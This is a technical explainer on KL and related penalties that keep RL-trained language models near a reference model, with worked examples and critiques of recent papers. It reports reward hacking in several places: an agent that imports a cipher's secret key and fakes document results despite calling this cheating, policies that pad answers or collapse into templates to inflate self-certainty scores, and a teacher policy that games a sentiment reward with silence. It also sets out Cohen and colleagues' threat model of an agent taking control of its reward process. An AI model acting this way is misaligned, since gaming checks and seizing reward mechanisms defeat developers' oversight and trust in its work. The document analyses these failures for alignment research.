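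For normally distributed proxy scores and r = 0.8, best-of-n sampling meets this condition only up to about n = 20, where the KL divergence is about 2. The true reward need not fall beyond that point. For example, if the two rewards are jointly normal, the true gain is 0.8 times the proxy gain at every n. The condition is stricter because the guarantee has to cover the worst true reward compatible with the correlation, and the correlation only weakly constrains the true reward of outputs that the reference policy rarely produces.

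A rare output also shows why the bound uses chi-squared divergence instead of KL. Suppose the policy gives 1% of its probability to a response that the reference policy writes once in 100,000 attempts, so that w = 1,000. This response contributes only 0.07 to the KL divergence but about 10 to χ². Because the reference so rarely writes it, the judge's error on it could be as large as 190 standard deviations while the overall correlation on reference outputs remained 0.8. The policy writes it 1% of the time, so the judge's average error on the policy's outputs could then be 1.9 standard deviations.

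The guarantee does not cover outputs to which the reference policy gives zero probability, because the correlation does not limit their true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which their bound never rises above zero even though some policy improves both rewards. Developers can seldom measure r precisely, because doing so requires the true reward.

### Which kind of drift to penalise

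Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties on drift in five settings: simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes, and a language model trained against a reward model. They compared KL with chi-squared divergence. They also compared a penalty on the distribution of actions in each state with one on the distribution of states and actions the policy visits. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty strength; higher is better. Traffic and insulin rewards are in thousands.

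| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | Actions, KL | Actions, χ² | States and actions, KL | States and actions, χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

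Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than the reference policy. In the four simulations, penalising drift in states and actions together worked better than penalising actions alone, and chi-squared worked better than KL for the joint penalty. For actions alone, neither divergence was consistently better. Penalising states alone was less reliable, and in the traffic simulation the chi-squared version reached only −2.18. Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose each penalty's strength, so a developer without access to it would probably get worse results.

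A policy can stay close to the reference policy's actions and still reach very different states. If an insulin-dosing policy gives slightly less insulin than usual at each step, the patient's glucose gradually moves far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty of this general type on action distributions can guarantee an improvement in every environment.

Standard language-model training avoids this problem. The state is the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so the KL divergence between the models' next-token distributions already accounts for the states they reach. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of penalty to differ once training involves tools or multi-turn conversations.

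For the language model, chi-squared's advantage in true reward was small compared with the variation between KL runs. The advantage was clearer when GPT-4o-mini compared the trained policy's responses with the reference policy's. The five chi-squared runs won between 52% and 54% of the comparisons. The KL runs had a similar median, 51.5%, but one won only 12% because the policy had learned to exploit the reward model. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the proxy 70 million, so the experiment is weak evidence about today's much larger systems.

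A penalty also depends on an accurate estimate of w. In the simulations, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to estimate it. Liu and colleagues found that the resulting policies still visited some states that the reference policy rarely reached, but training that network more thoroughly made these visits much rarer. With language models, developers can calculate the ratio directly from the two models' log-probabilities.

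### Can a cautious start make hacking worse?

These results favour staying close to a reference model, but Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that staying closer in preference training led to more reward hacking in later reinforcement learning. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter model on preference pairs with β, which sets the penalty for drifting from the reference, at 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then trained each version by reinforcement learning on a proxy reward, the average score of three reward models, and tracked its accuracy on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. They measured hacking by how far the proxy reward exceeded accuracy, each relative to its starting value, and added up the positive gaps over training. The totals rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

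Sahoo and colleagues conclude that a high β narrows the range of responses and pushes them outside the reward models' training data, where the reward models disagree and the policy can exploit their errors. Disagreement did rise with β, from 1.80 to 2.09, but their distance measurements contradict the claim that responses move outside the training data. The average distance between the policy's responses and the centre of that data fell from 0.175 at the lowest β to 0.163 at the highest, so the most conservative policy was the closest. They acknowledge this elsewhere and suggest that low diversity and reward-model disagreement interact in some other way.

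The evidence for a narrower range of responses is also thin. Entropy, which measures how spread out a model's predictions are, was between 0.81 and 0.82 for all three versions before reinforcement learning. The paper's main text states that entropy falls as β rises, but the proof in its appendix reaches the opposite result. The proof also omits a term for the reference model's own probabilities. With that term included, entropy can rise or fall as β rises. In the earlier example with answers of 408 and 398, the optimal policy's entropy rises from 0.20 at β = 0.25 to 0.69 at β = 1, then falls towards 0.56 as β becomes very large.

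The hacking totals are also hard to interpret. The gap was negative for most of training, which by the paper's definition means accuracy had grown more than the proxy reward. At the lowest β it reached −3 million, which would make sense if the measured accuracy started at zero and the calculation divided by a tiny constant. The total ignores negative gaps, however large. Three values would also fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, and the penalty during reinforcement learning increased with β too. The experiment would need repeated runs with that later penalty held fixed to show that the conservative start caused the extra hacking.

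## Probability under the reference model as a check on each output

A KL penalty limits the policy's average drift, but training code computes it one token at a time, so every output gets a score of its own. The cost of writing token y_t is

cost_t = β [ log π(y_t|x, y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t) ]

Adding these costs over a response gives β times its log-ratio, and the trainer subtracts that total from the reward.

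Suppose the policy has written "340 +" in the multiplication problem and has three more tokens to write. The table compares the correct and mistaken continuations at β = 0.1, with a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one.

| Continuation | Policy's probabilities | Reference model's probabilities | Log-ratios | Cost | Reward minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 = 408 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 | 1.10, 0, 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
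| 58 = 398 | 0.05, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 | −2.48, 0, 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The correct continuation gets a penalty of 0.11 because the policy writes "68" three times as often as the reference model does. The mistaken one gains 0.25 because the policy now writes "58" much less often than the reference model. Averaged over everything the policy might write at a position, the penalty is a KL divergence and can't be negative. At this β, the reward is large enough to give the correct answer the higher total. With β above 0.28, the mistake would have the higher total, and training would push the policy back towards it.

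The penalty does not depend on whether the text is correct. If 58 were the right number and 68 the mistake, the penalties would be the same, and a policy that wrote "58" exactly as often as the reference model would receive no penalty for the error. The penalty measures how much more likely a text is under the policy than under the reference model. This makes it a useful check when text that is unusual for the reference model tends to be bad, as it often is when a policy exploits a reward model. But a correct method that the reference model rarely uses is penalized as much as an equally rare trick.

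The KL penalty coefficient, β, can change during training. Lambert describes how Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues chose a target KL divergence and let a feedback controller adjust β. At each step, the controller computes the difference between the measured KL and the target as a fraction of the target, limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies β by one plus a tenth of the result. If the target is 10 and the measured KL is 15, β rises by 2%. Runs with different random seeds then end up with about the same drift, which makes them easier to compare. Most later developers returned to a small, constant β.

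### Practice in 2026

Many developers of reasoning models have since set β to zero. Their rewards usually come from programs that check answers, which Lambert considers much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large open-weight model, says the KL term was removed to speed up improvement. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) and *Terminal-RSI* (2026) also use no penalty in training agents to work through a computer's command line. According to Lambert, who worked on Tmax, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. He adds that Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model without any reference policy.

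A policy's drift from the reference model can level off even without the penalty. Lambert shows a run with β = 0 on a 7-billion-parameter model in which the reward climbed over about a million episodes while the KL divergence from the reference model rose and then levelled off unevenly. He also cites Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that a model trained on its own samples tends to reach solutions close to where it started.

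Newer methods often limit a different kind of drift, between the policy in training and the copy of it that wrote the responses. In large systems, one program generates text and another computes gradients, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. The gap widens when the trainer makes several updates from one batch, or when an agent's task takes so long that the weights change before it finishes. GLM-5's developers ignore a token if one program's probability for it is more than twice the other's.

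The older safeguard comes from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the update rule from which GRPO derives. PPO stops pushing a token's probability further once the ratio of its new probability to its old one leaves a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that this ratio is a poor guide to how much the distribution has changed. Raising a rare token from 0.00001 to 0.001 gives a ratio of 100, although only 0.1% of the probability has moved. Lowering a common token from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19% of the probability, yet the ratio of 0.81 is within the range. The paper's method, DPPO, instead measures the difference between the two probabilities and blocks updates that would widen it beyond a threshold, which Ivison and colleagues set at 0.1.

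Qi and colleagues tested whether such a limit is needed by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems. The initial model could sometimes solve each one, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy in training. Methods without a limit collapsed as the gap between the two programs grew, while DPPO came close to a perfect score. A limit measured from the training program's own recomputed probabilities also failed, so the limit has to be measured from the probabilities with which the text was sampled. Most of the damage came from very few updates. In poorly rewarded responses, blocking only the updates that cut a token's probability by more than 0.5 was enough to stabilise training, and these were at most 0.5% of all updates.

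This safeguard keeps the updates reliable, but it doesn't preserve the original model's standard, because the sampling copy is only a few updates old and moves along with the policy. If a token's probability rises by 0.05 each time the copy is refreshed, the difference between the policy and the copy never exceeds a threshold of 0.1, but after 18 refreshes the probability has gone from 0.05 to 0.95.

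Without a fixed reference model, the quality of the outputs depends on the reward. Ivison and colleagues had a language model inspect the checking programs for their tasks, and it rated 76.4% of them too weak to enforce a correct solution. They repaired most of these before the final training run. In a light check of the trained 9-billion-parameter agent, they still found two clear attempts to cheat. In one, the agent had to break a cipher but imported the secret key from the cipher's own code. It then wrote in its reasoning that this was cheating and needed to be fixed, but submitted the solution anyway. In the other, it deleted the documents it was supposed to process, created placeholders and wrote the results by hand. Both attempts scored zero. Ivison and colleagues did not do a comparable check of a run with a KL penalty, so it is unclear whether a penalty would have prevented these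 attempts.

### When the reference model cannot rule out bad behaviour

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a weakness in using a model trained to imitate people as the reference model. The developer may trust those people to avoid certain bad outcomes and want the policy to behave much as they would, but the penalty only keeps the policy close to the model's imitation of them.

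With ordinary distances this would be enough, because two points that are both near a third point must be near each other. KL divergence has no such rule, which mathematicians call the triangle inequality. Suppose the trusted people, τ, never take a certain action, but the reference model gives it a probability of 1%. The imitation is good by the usual measure, since

KL(τ ‖ π_ref) = −log 0.99 ≈ 0.01

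If the policy is identical to the reference model, its penalty is zero, but KL(π ‖ τ) is infinite. This is because the policy does something 1% of the time that the trusted people never do, which contributes the term 0.01 × log(0.01/0). Replacing 1% with a smaller positive probability brings the imitation error arbitrarily close to zero, but the divergence stays infinite.

The policy in this proof still takes the action only 1% of the time, but a reward can raise that share. If a policy always takes an action that has probability p under the reference model, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, its KL divergence from that model is −log p. For p = 1%, that is 4.6 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. The chi-squared divergence from the previous section would be 99 for the same change.

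Ordinary training on examples does little to remove this leftover probability. It minimises KL(τ ‖ π_ref), which is large if the model gives too little probability to something people do, but barely changes if the model gives a little probability to something they never do. In familiar situations, enough examples can bring the leftover probability close to zero. In a new situation, the examples leave many possibilities open, and a careful imitator has to spread some probability over them.

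Cohen and colleagues make this argument precise using Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that no computer can carry out in full. Its hypotheses are all the programs that could have produced the data. A program of n bits gets a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more, and Bayes' rule updates the weights as data arrive. The prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions. When the data are a history of trusted people's actions, this average serves as the reference model.

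Suppose an event E now happens for the first time. Theorem 1 in the paper concerns a policy that wants to maximise some reward function U from this point on. For any level of reward v below the best achievable, there is a policy whose expected reward exceeds v and which satisfies

KL(π ‖ π_ref) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K( v · π_ref(h) )

in bits, each of which is about 0.69 nats. K stands for the length of the shortest program that computes something, h is the history so far, and d is a small constant that covers the code for a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. (The published statement divides the sum by log 2, but the proof gives the sum itself.) The last term is the hardest to interpret. Since v can be any level below the maximum, one can often choose it to make the product a simple number, perhaps at some cost in reward.

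The proof starts with any program in the mixture and builds a variant that behaves identically until E happens, then searches for a policy worth more than v and follows it. The variant needs extra code to recognise E, compute the reward and run the search. If this takes Δ bits, where Δ is the sum in the theorem, the variant's prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's. The two programs make the same predictions before E happens, so data seen before E doesn't change the ratio of their weights. Because every program has such a variant, the variants together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight once E occurs. The reference model therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it, so neither the log-ratio nor its average can exceed Δ bits.

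If Δ is 30 bits, the whole change adds at most 21 nats of divergence from the reference model, however long the policy acts. Over a million tokens, that averages about 0.00002 nats per token. The policy can also imitate the reference model, adding no divergence, until something simple and new happens, and only then switch to seeking reward.

The theorem shows that such a policy exists, not that training would find it. The policy is a safety problem only if near-maximal reward requires bad behaviour. Cohen and colleagues argue that this is plausible for a very capable agent, which might get the highest lasting reward by taking control of the process that assigns it. The proof doesn't depend on what the trusted people did, so it holds even if they never did anything similar.

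### Why more data helps so slowly

The amount of training data does not appear in the bound either. More data can only use up the simple events, so the events that are still unprecedented take longer to describe and K(E) grows. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including log log t.

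Their proof uses the event "the time is now step T", which happens only once. Describing it takes about as many bits as describing T, and some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. After a billion steps, for instance, "step 10¹⁰⁰" is still to come. The proof doesn't show how soon such an event will occur, and step 10¹⁰⁰ is beyond any real agent's lifetime. In practice, the argument relies on simple surprises occurring much sooner. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

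Replacing KL with another divergence does not necessarily help. Total variation distance measures how much probability has moved, so a limit of 0.1 would let a policy take an action 10% of the time even if the reference model never takes it. A finite KL divergence would rule that action out. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under a limit on total variation, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the reference model imitates the trusted people perfectly.

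### An experiment with Mixtral

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model, using Mixtral-8x7B, a model that had only been pre-trained, as the reference. The policy played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral also wrote the student's replies. A small classifier rated how positive each reply sounded on a scale from 0 to 1, and that rating was the policy's reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

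A constant penalty per unit of KL was hard to tune. Once the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward could outweigh the penalty, but a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the policy from learning anything. The researchers therefore built a policy whose total KL over an episode could not exceed a fixed budget. They trained three policies with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it got much less reward than the others.

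With a budget of 20 nats, the policy learned to say nothing. When the teacher's message was empty, the student's reply was empty too, and the classifier rated that reply as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more of these exchanges into the episode. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the policy to change the spacing or force every reply to be empty, but it used almost all of that budget to move the conversation towards silence and partly succeeded.

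The first few empty messages accounted for most of the KL divergence. They were improbable under Mixtral, but once several were in the context, Mixtral itself predicted more, so further empty messages added almost no KL. When the researchers doubled the episode length and kept the same total KL budget, empty messages became more frequent in the 20-nat case and stayed about as frequent in the 10-nat case, even though the average KL per token was lower. A policy's behaviour can therefore change completely while its average KL per token stays low.

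Cohen and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo to compare transcripts and found that the teacher got worse when the policy had more room to pursue the reward. GPT-3.5-turbo rated Mixtral's own teacher above the 10-nat policy in 84.7% of comparisons and above the 20-nat policy in 88.7%, and it rated the 10-nat policy above the 20-nat one in 82.3%.

A policy that does something every time can stay within 10 nats only if the reference model does it at least once in about 22,000 attempts. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student's remarks with silence, so they infer that the policy was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's imitation of it. This inference rests on a judgement about the training data rather than a measurement. Mixtral learned from many kinds of text, and some of it may well contain runs of empty lines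 after speakers' names.

The researchers acknowledge that present systems are too weak to show the failure exactly as the theory describes. Mixtral is not a Solomonoff inductor, although it was trained to minimise the same kind of prediction error. The theory also predicts that near-optimal behaviour will be simple because a short program can search for it. Silence is simple for a more ordinary reason, so the experiment did not test that step. It supports the narrower claim that a policy can steer an imitative reference model into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow, while incurring only a small penalty for departing from the reference model.

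### A reference model that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic reference model, based on earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. Instead of averaging its hypotheses about the trusted people, it keeps the most plausible ones and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose there are two plausible hypotheses and three possible actions:

| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Ask for help |
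|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 | – |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | – |
| Pessimistic reference model | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.22 |

The lowest values add up to 0.78, and with the remaining probability of 0.22, the imitator asks a person what to do. It never takes action C, because under one plausible account of the trusted people, they would never take it.

If the true description of the trusted people, τ, is among the retained hypotheses, the pessimistic probability of an action can't exceed the true one. A smaller probability in the denominator makes the log-ratio larger, so

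KL(π ‖ π_pessimistic) ≥ KL(π ‖ τ)

A policy that stays within any given KL budget of the pessimistic model is therefore within the same budget of the trusted people, a guarantee that ordinary imitation lacked. The true description stays in the set with high probability if the rule for discarding hypotheses is lenient enough. But a more lenient rule also leaves more hypotheses that can disagree, which leads to more requests for help.

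The agent could make a considerable number of requests. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time. This forces requests to become rare but does not limit their total number. If the probability of asking at step t were 1/√t, for example, the condition would hold, yet the agent would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps. Staying close to trusted people also limits how far the policy can surpass them. The most serious obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator, so there are no experiments with it. Cohen and colleagues mention an ensemble as a possible first step, but hesitate to endorse it where mistakes could be catastrophic.

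### When the reference model is too certain

An ideal Bayesian imitator spreads its probability widely in new situations, but a neural network fitted to a limited set of examples may concentrate it. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found this in simulated robots in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*. Their reference policies were neural networks trained to copy expert demonstrations, and in each state the network predicted a normal distribution over the robot's movements. The variance should grow in states far from the demonstrations, where the network has little evidence, but it shrank towards zero.

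The KL divergence between two normal distributions shows why this is harmful. If the policy has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the reference has μ₀ and σ₀, then

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = log(σ₀/σ) + ( σ² + (μ − μ₀)² ) / (2σ₀²) − ½

Suppose the policy's variance is 0.01 and the means differ by 0.5. If the reference's variance is also 0.01, the divergence is 12.5. If it is 0.001, the divergence is 128. The penalty's pull on a chosen movement a also becomes ten times stronger, because it is proportional to (a − μ₀)/σ₀², where μ₀ and σ₀² are the reference's mean and variance. If the reference's variance is smallest in the states where its predictions are least reliable, the penalty pushes the policy hardest to copy the reference in those states.

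Rudner and colleagues isolated the effect of the reference's variance by keeping its mean fixed. The mean alone achieved 60% of the best possible performance. They trained walking robots with the variance held constant at 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. As the variance fell, the KL penalty and the gradients exploded, and the robots' returns either collapsed or improved much less. At still smaller variances, the numbers became too large for the computer to represent.

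Setting a minimum variance prevents the overflow but doesn't solve the problem, because the penalty still pulls the policy towards a poor mean. In a task where a simulated hand opens a door, Rudner and colleagues compared reference policies that shared the same mean, which succeeded about 80% of the time, but estimated the variance in different ways. Policies trained with variances from neural networks, including ensembles, succeeded at most 20% of the time and later got worse, even though the reference variances had a floor of about 0.01. With a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows away from the data, the success rate was nearly 100%. Ensembles were competitive with the Gaussian process on a simulated running task with 15 demonstrations. Still, the door result is a reason to be cautious about using an ensemble as a pessimistic imitator, since its members can all be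 confident on the same unfamiliar inputs.

These experiments involved only continuous movements, and the explosion should be milder for language models. The penalty on a movement grows with the square of its distance from the reference's mean, divided by the variance. A token has no such distance. The most it can cost is −β log π_ref, when the policy is certain to write it. If the reference model's probability for a token falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, this maximum only doubles, from 6.9β to 13.8β. The gradient behaves similarly. For the policy's logit z_i of token i at one position, it is

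∂KL/∂z_i = π_i ( log(π_i/π_ref,i) − KL )

so it grows with the logarithm of the reference model's probability, not with its inverse.

The underlying error can still carry over. If a reference model assigns too much probability to one next token, every good alternative gets a large penalty, and these penalties add up over a long response. Reference models copied after supervised fine-tuning are often overconfident, at least on multiple-choice and factual questions. Rudner and colleagues' experiments don't address whether they become more overconfident on the unfamiliar prefixes that a trained policy writes.

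The two groups propose opposite remedies. Rudner and colleagues want the reference model to spread its probability widely where it has little evidence, so that the policy is free to explore and follow the reward. Their tasks are simulations with rewards that measure success directly, so exploration can do little harm. Cohen and colleagues want the reference model to assign little probability there, because they assume that the reward is flawed and that a policy free to follow it may do something terrible. Raising the reference model's temperature shows the conflict. Suppose the reference model chooses between two tokens and gives one of them a probability of one in a million. At a temperature of 2, that becomes about one in a thousand, which halves the KL penalty for always writing that token, whether it begins a better solution or a harmful one.

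## Rewarding the policy with the reference model's confidence

A KL penalty only restrains a policy whose reward comes from somewhere else. A developer with no gold answers and no reward model can instead use the reference model's confidence as the entire reward. The idea has some support, because language models tend to be less confident on problems they can't solve, so text that raises confidence may also be better text. Zhao and colleagues tested it with self-certainty, the average KL divergence from a uniform distribution U to the scoring model's next-token distribution p. At a single position, the divergence works out as

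KL(U ‖ p) = −log |V| − (1/|V|) Σ_j log p_j

where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Every token has the same weight, whether or not the policy wrote it, so the score depends mainly on how close to zero the scoring model puts the unlikely tokens. With a vocabulary of four, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score 2.08. Probabilities of 0.97, 0.0298, 0.0001 and 0.0001 score 4.10, although the top token is no more probable than before. The score has no upper limit, because it keeps growing as any probability approaches zero.

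### One training step

Suppose a developer freezes a copy of the base model as the scorer. The policy writes seven responses to a problem. The frozen model processes the problem and each response in a single pass, producing a next-token distribution at every position. The training code computes the divergence at each position and averages it over the response.

Suppose six responses score 14 and one scores 16. The mean is 14.29 and the standard deviation is 0.70, so GRPO gives the highest-scoring response an advantage of 2.45 and the others −0.41. The update then makes every token of that response more probable, including any that have nothing to do with the problem. The calculation doesn't use the gold answer.

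Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences between scores. Scores of 14.00 and 14.02 would produce the same advantages as 14 and 16, so training pushes the policy towards higher confidence just as strongly when the scores barely differ.

Zhao and colleagues' main method, INTUITOR, takes these steps but scores with the current policy instead of a frozen copy. Fifty-eight updates on the MATH problem set raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 500 held-out problems from 54.4% to 61.2%. Training with gold answers raised it to 63.6%. The score must have carried some information, because random rewards badly damaged the same model.

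A 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 0.2% to 71.1% on the school math problems in GSM8K. At the start of training, it wrote mostly repetitive text in the chat format, so much of the gain probably came from learning to produce a readable answer rather than from better mathematical ability.

### A frozen scorer against an updated one

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of freezing the scorer by comparing two training runs, each with 224 responses per update. A fixed base model scored the responses in one run, and the current policy scored them in the other. Near the 100th update, the policy with the frozen scorer learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. This raised the score, but responses suddenly became much longer and validation accuracy collapsed. The run scored by the current policy remained stable.

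Appending text pays because self-certainty is an average over tokens. Suppose one response solves the problem correctly in 200 tokens with an average score of 14. Another gets it wrong in 200 tokens averaging 13, then adds 300 tokens of an easy, solved problem averaging 18. Its overall score is

(200 × 13 + 300 × 18) / 500 = 16

The wrong response scores higher, and a longer addition would raise its average further, to 17.5 with 1,800 extra tokens. Extra text raises the average whenever its own average score is above that of the response so far, whether or not it answers the question. Adding up the scores instead of averaging them would be worse, because a KL divergence is never negative and extra text could therefore never lower the total.

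Because the reference model's weights are fixed, adding the same text after the same response earns the same score at every update, so the policy can keep improving on an exploit once it has found one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that updating the scorer prevents such hacking, because the reward then changes along with the policy.

Other results in their paper suggest that this conclusion is too broad. When they first applied INTUITOR to a 7-billion-parameter model, the model already tended to solve the given problem and then start an unrelated one. Training with the updated scorer strengthened this tendency, and the model's behaviour collapsed. A simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more responses per problem fixed this. The prompt for the 3-billion-parameter model had already included an instruction to stop immediately after the final answer, which may have helped to limit the same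 behaviour.

Zhao and colleagues also tried rewarding the average log-probability that the current policy gave to its own tokens. Responses became longer and training became unstable. This reward has the same weakness as self-certainty, since a long stretch of predictable text raises the average. Updating the scorer did not remove this weakness.

An updated scorer also lets the policy raise the score for the same text by becoming more certain, whereas with a frozen scorer it can change its score only by changing its text. In the four-token vocabulary, a position with probabilities of 0.9 for one token and 0.033 for each of the others scores 1.19. If training raises the top probability to 0.99 and divides the rest equally, the same text scores 2.89 at that position. GRPO rewards only differences within a group, so the policy gains nothing by becoming equally certain about every response. But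 each update reinforces the responses about which the policy is already most certain, which tends to make it more certain about them at the next update.

### Longer runs with an updated scorer

In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained models on updated self-certainty for much longer. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 72.9% on GSM8K at update 40, fell to 22.4% by update 160 and scored zero from update 200 onwards. Its responses shrank from about 990 tokens to about 100 and came to follow a template. They began with an introduction to a step-by-step approach, repeated the name of the first step and ended without an answer.

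The policy earned its reward with this template by writing short, almost fully predictable text, whereas the exploit found with the frozen scorer relied on long additions. The policy's prediction entropy had fallen from 2.4 to 0.08 nats by update 60, but the model still scored 64.8% on GSM8K at update 80, so the loss of variety came well before most of the loss of accuracy.

The table shows how the runs differed. The results in the last two rows are accuracies on GSM8K.

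| Run | Scorer | Responses per update | Updates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, comparison | Frozen | 224 | – | Exploited near update 100 |
| Zhao and colleagues, comparison | Updated | 224 | – | Stable |
| Zhao and colleagues, main runs, 1.5B and 3B | Updated | 896 | 58 | Accuracy improved |
| Joarder and colleagues, 1.5B | Updated | 882 | 340 | 72.9% at update 40, zero from update 200 |
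| Joarder and colleagues, 3B | Updated | 882 | 340 | 82.5% at update 40, zero at update 340 |

The main difference is the length of training. Fifty-eight updates are about one pass through the 7,500 MATH problems, while 340 are nearly six. If Joarder and colleagues had stopped their 3-billion-parameter run after one pass, they would also have reported a success. The comparison of scorers was also small. By the time the policy exploited the frozen scorer, it had trained on about 22,000 responses, fewer than the roughly 35,000 that Joarder and colleagues had used when their models were at their best.

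The learning rate does not explain the collapse of the two smaller models, because it matched the one in Zhao and colleagues' list of settings. The KL penalties are harder to compare, because Zhao and colleagues give β as 0.005 in their main text but 0.0005 in their list of settings. Joarder and colleagues used 0.005. If the list is right, their two smaller models collapsed even though the KL penalty, measured against a frozen reference model, was ten times as strong.

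Joarder and colleagues also saw a 7-billion-parameter model drop to zero by update 100, and they take this as evidence that the failure gets worse as models become more capable. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they used the same learning rate as for the smaller models, and Zhao and colleagues had already reported that this rate made a 7-billion-parameter model deteriorate after a brief improvement. In Zhao and colleagues' runs, a rate one third as high was stable over 117 updates. A newer model, Qwen3-1.7B, declined more slowly under Joarder and colleagues' settings. Its accuracy on MATH problems fell from 62.6% at update 40 to 51.0% at update 200, slightly below where it had started.

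These runs show that updating the scorer doesn't always prevent reward hacking. They don't show which kind of scorer would have lasted longer, because they were single runs and none used a frozen scorer. Freezing the scorer might not have prevented the template either. A frozen model also becomes more certain about the next words when the text repeats an earlier phrase, so a repetitive response could score well with either kind of scorer.

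Joarder and colleagues delayed the collapse by adding a second reward for final answers that agree with the policy's other answers to the same problem. A template without an answer earns nothing from this reward. They had to normalise the two rewards separately, because self-certainty had 10 to 20 times as much influence on the update as agreement when they added the raw scores before normalising. With separate normalisation, the 1.5-billion-parameter model held up until about update 240, then its accuracy on GSM8K fell to 1.1% within 20 updates.

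A further penalty, KL-Cov, kept accuracy at 64.9% at update 340. It penalises any change from the probability with which the policy sampled a token, but only for the 2% of tokens that contribute most to the loss of entropy. These are mainly tokens that are already probable and belong to well-rewarded responses. When used on its own with self-certainty, KL-Cov doubled accuracy at update 160, to 46.2%, but accuracy still fell below 1% after update 200.

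### Belief about a particular answer

Self-certainty measures how sharp the predictions are, regardless of which outcomes are most likely. A frozen model can also supply its probability for a specific output, such as a grade or an action, and the training code compares that probability with a known target.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EDIT*, train a language model to grade exam answers against a mark scheme. They first fine-tune the grader on corrected examples of its own reasoning, then freeze a copy and continue with reinforcement learning. After each step of the policy's reasoning, the training code cuts the text off, appends the standard wording that introduces the final mark, and takes the frozen copy's probabilities for the possible marks. Their weighted average is the expected mark at that step. The code then applies a penalty for straying far from the gold mark, the one an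 examiner gave:

r_shape = −(1/M) (1/T) Σ_k max( 0, |m̂_k − m*| − b )

M is the maximum mark, T the number of steps, m̂_k the expected mark after step k, m* the gold mark and b a tolerance for small errors.

Suppose a question is worth 4 marks, the gold mark is 3 and the tolerance is 0.5. If the expected marks after four steps are 2.8, 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0, the error exceeds the tolerance by 1.0 at the second step and by 0.5 at the third. The penalty is 1.5/16, or about 0.09. Wu and colleagues multiply it by a weight and add it to the main reward, which depends on how close the final mark is to the gold mark. Two responses with the same final mark can therefore earn different rewards if the expected marks in one stray further beyond the tolerance at earlier steps.

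On biology questions that the grader had not seen in training, the penalty improved agreement with examiners by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This was an average over three pairs of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.011 to 0.030. But the test contained only two or three questions, each with many student answers. On history questions, the gain was 0.012 and the interval included zero. In a single run that skipped the fine-tuning stage, agreement was 0.518 with the penalty and 0.535 without it. The frozen copy may help only if it is already a fairly good grader.

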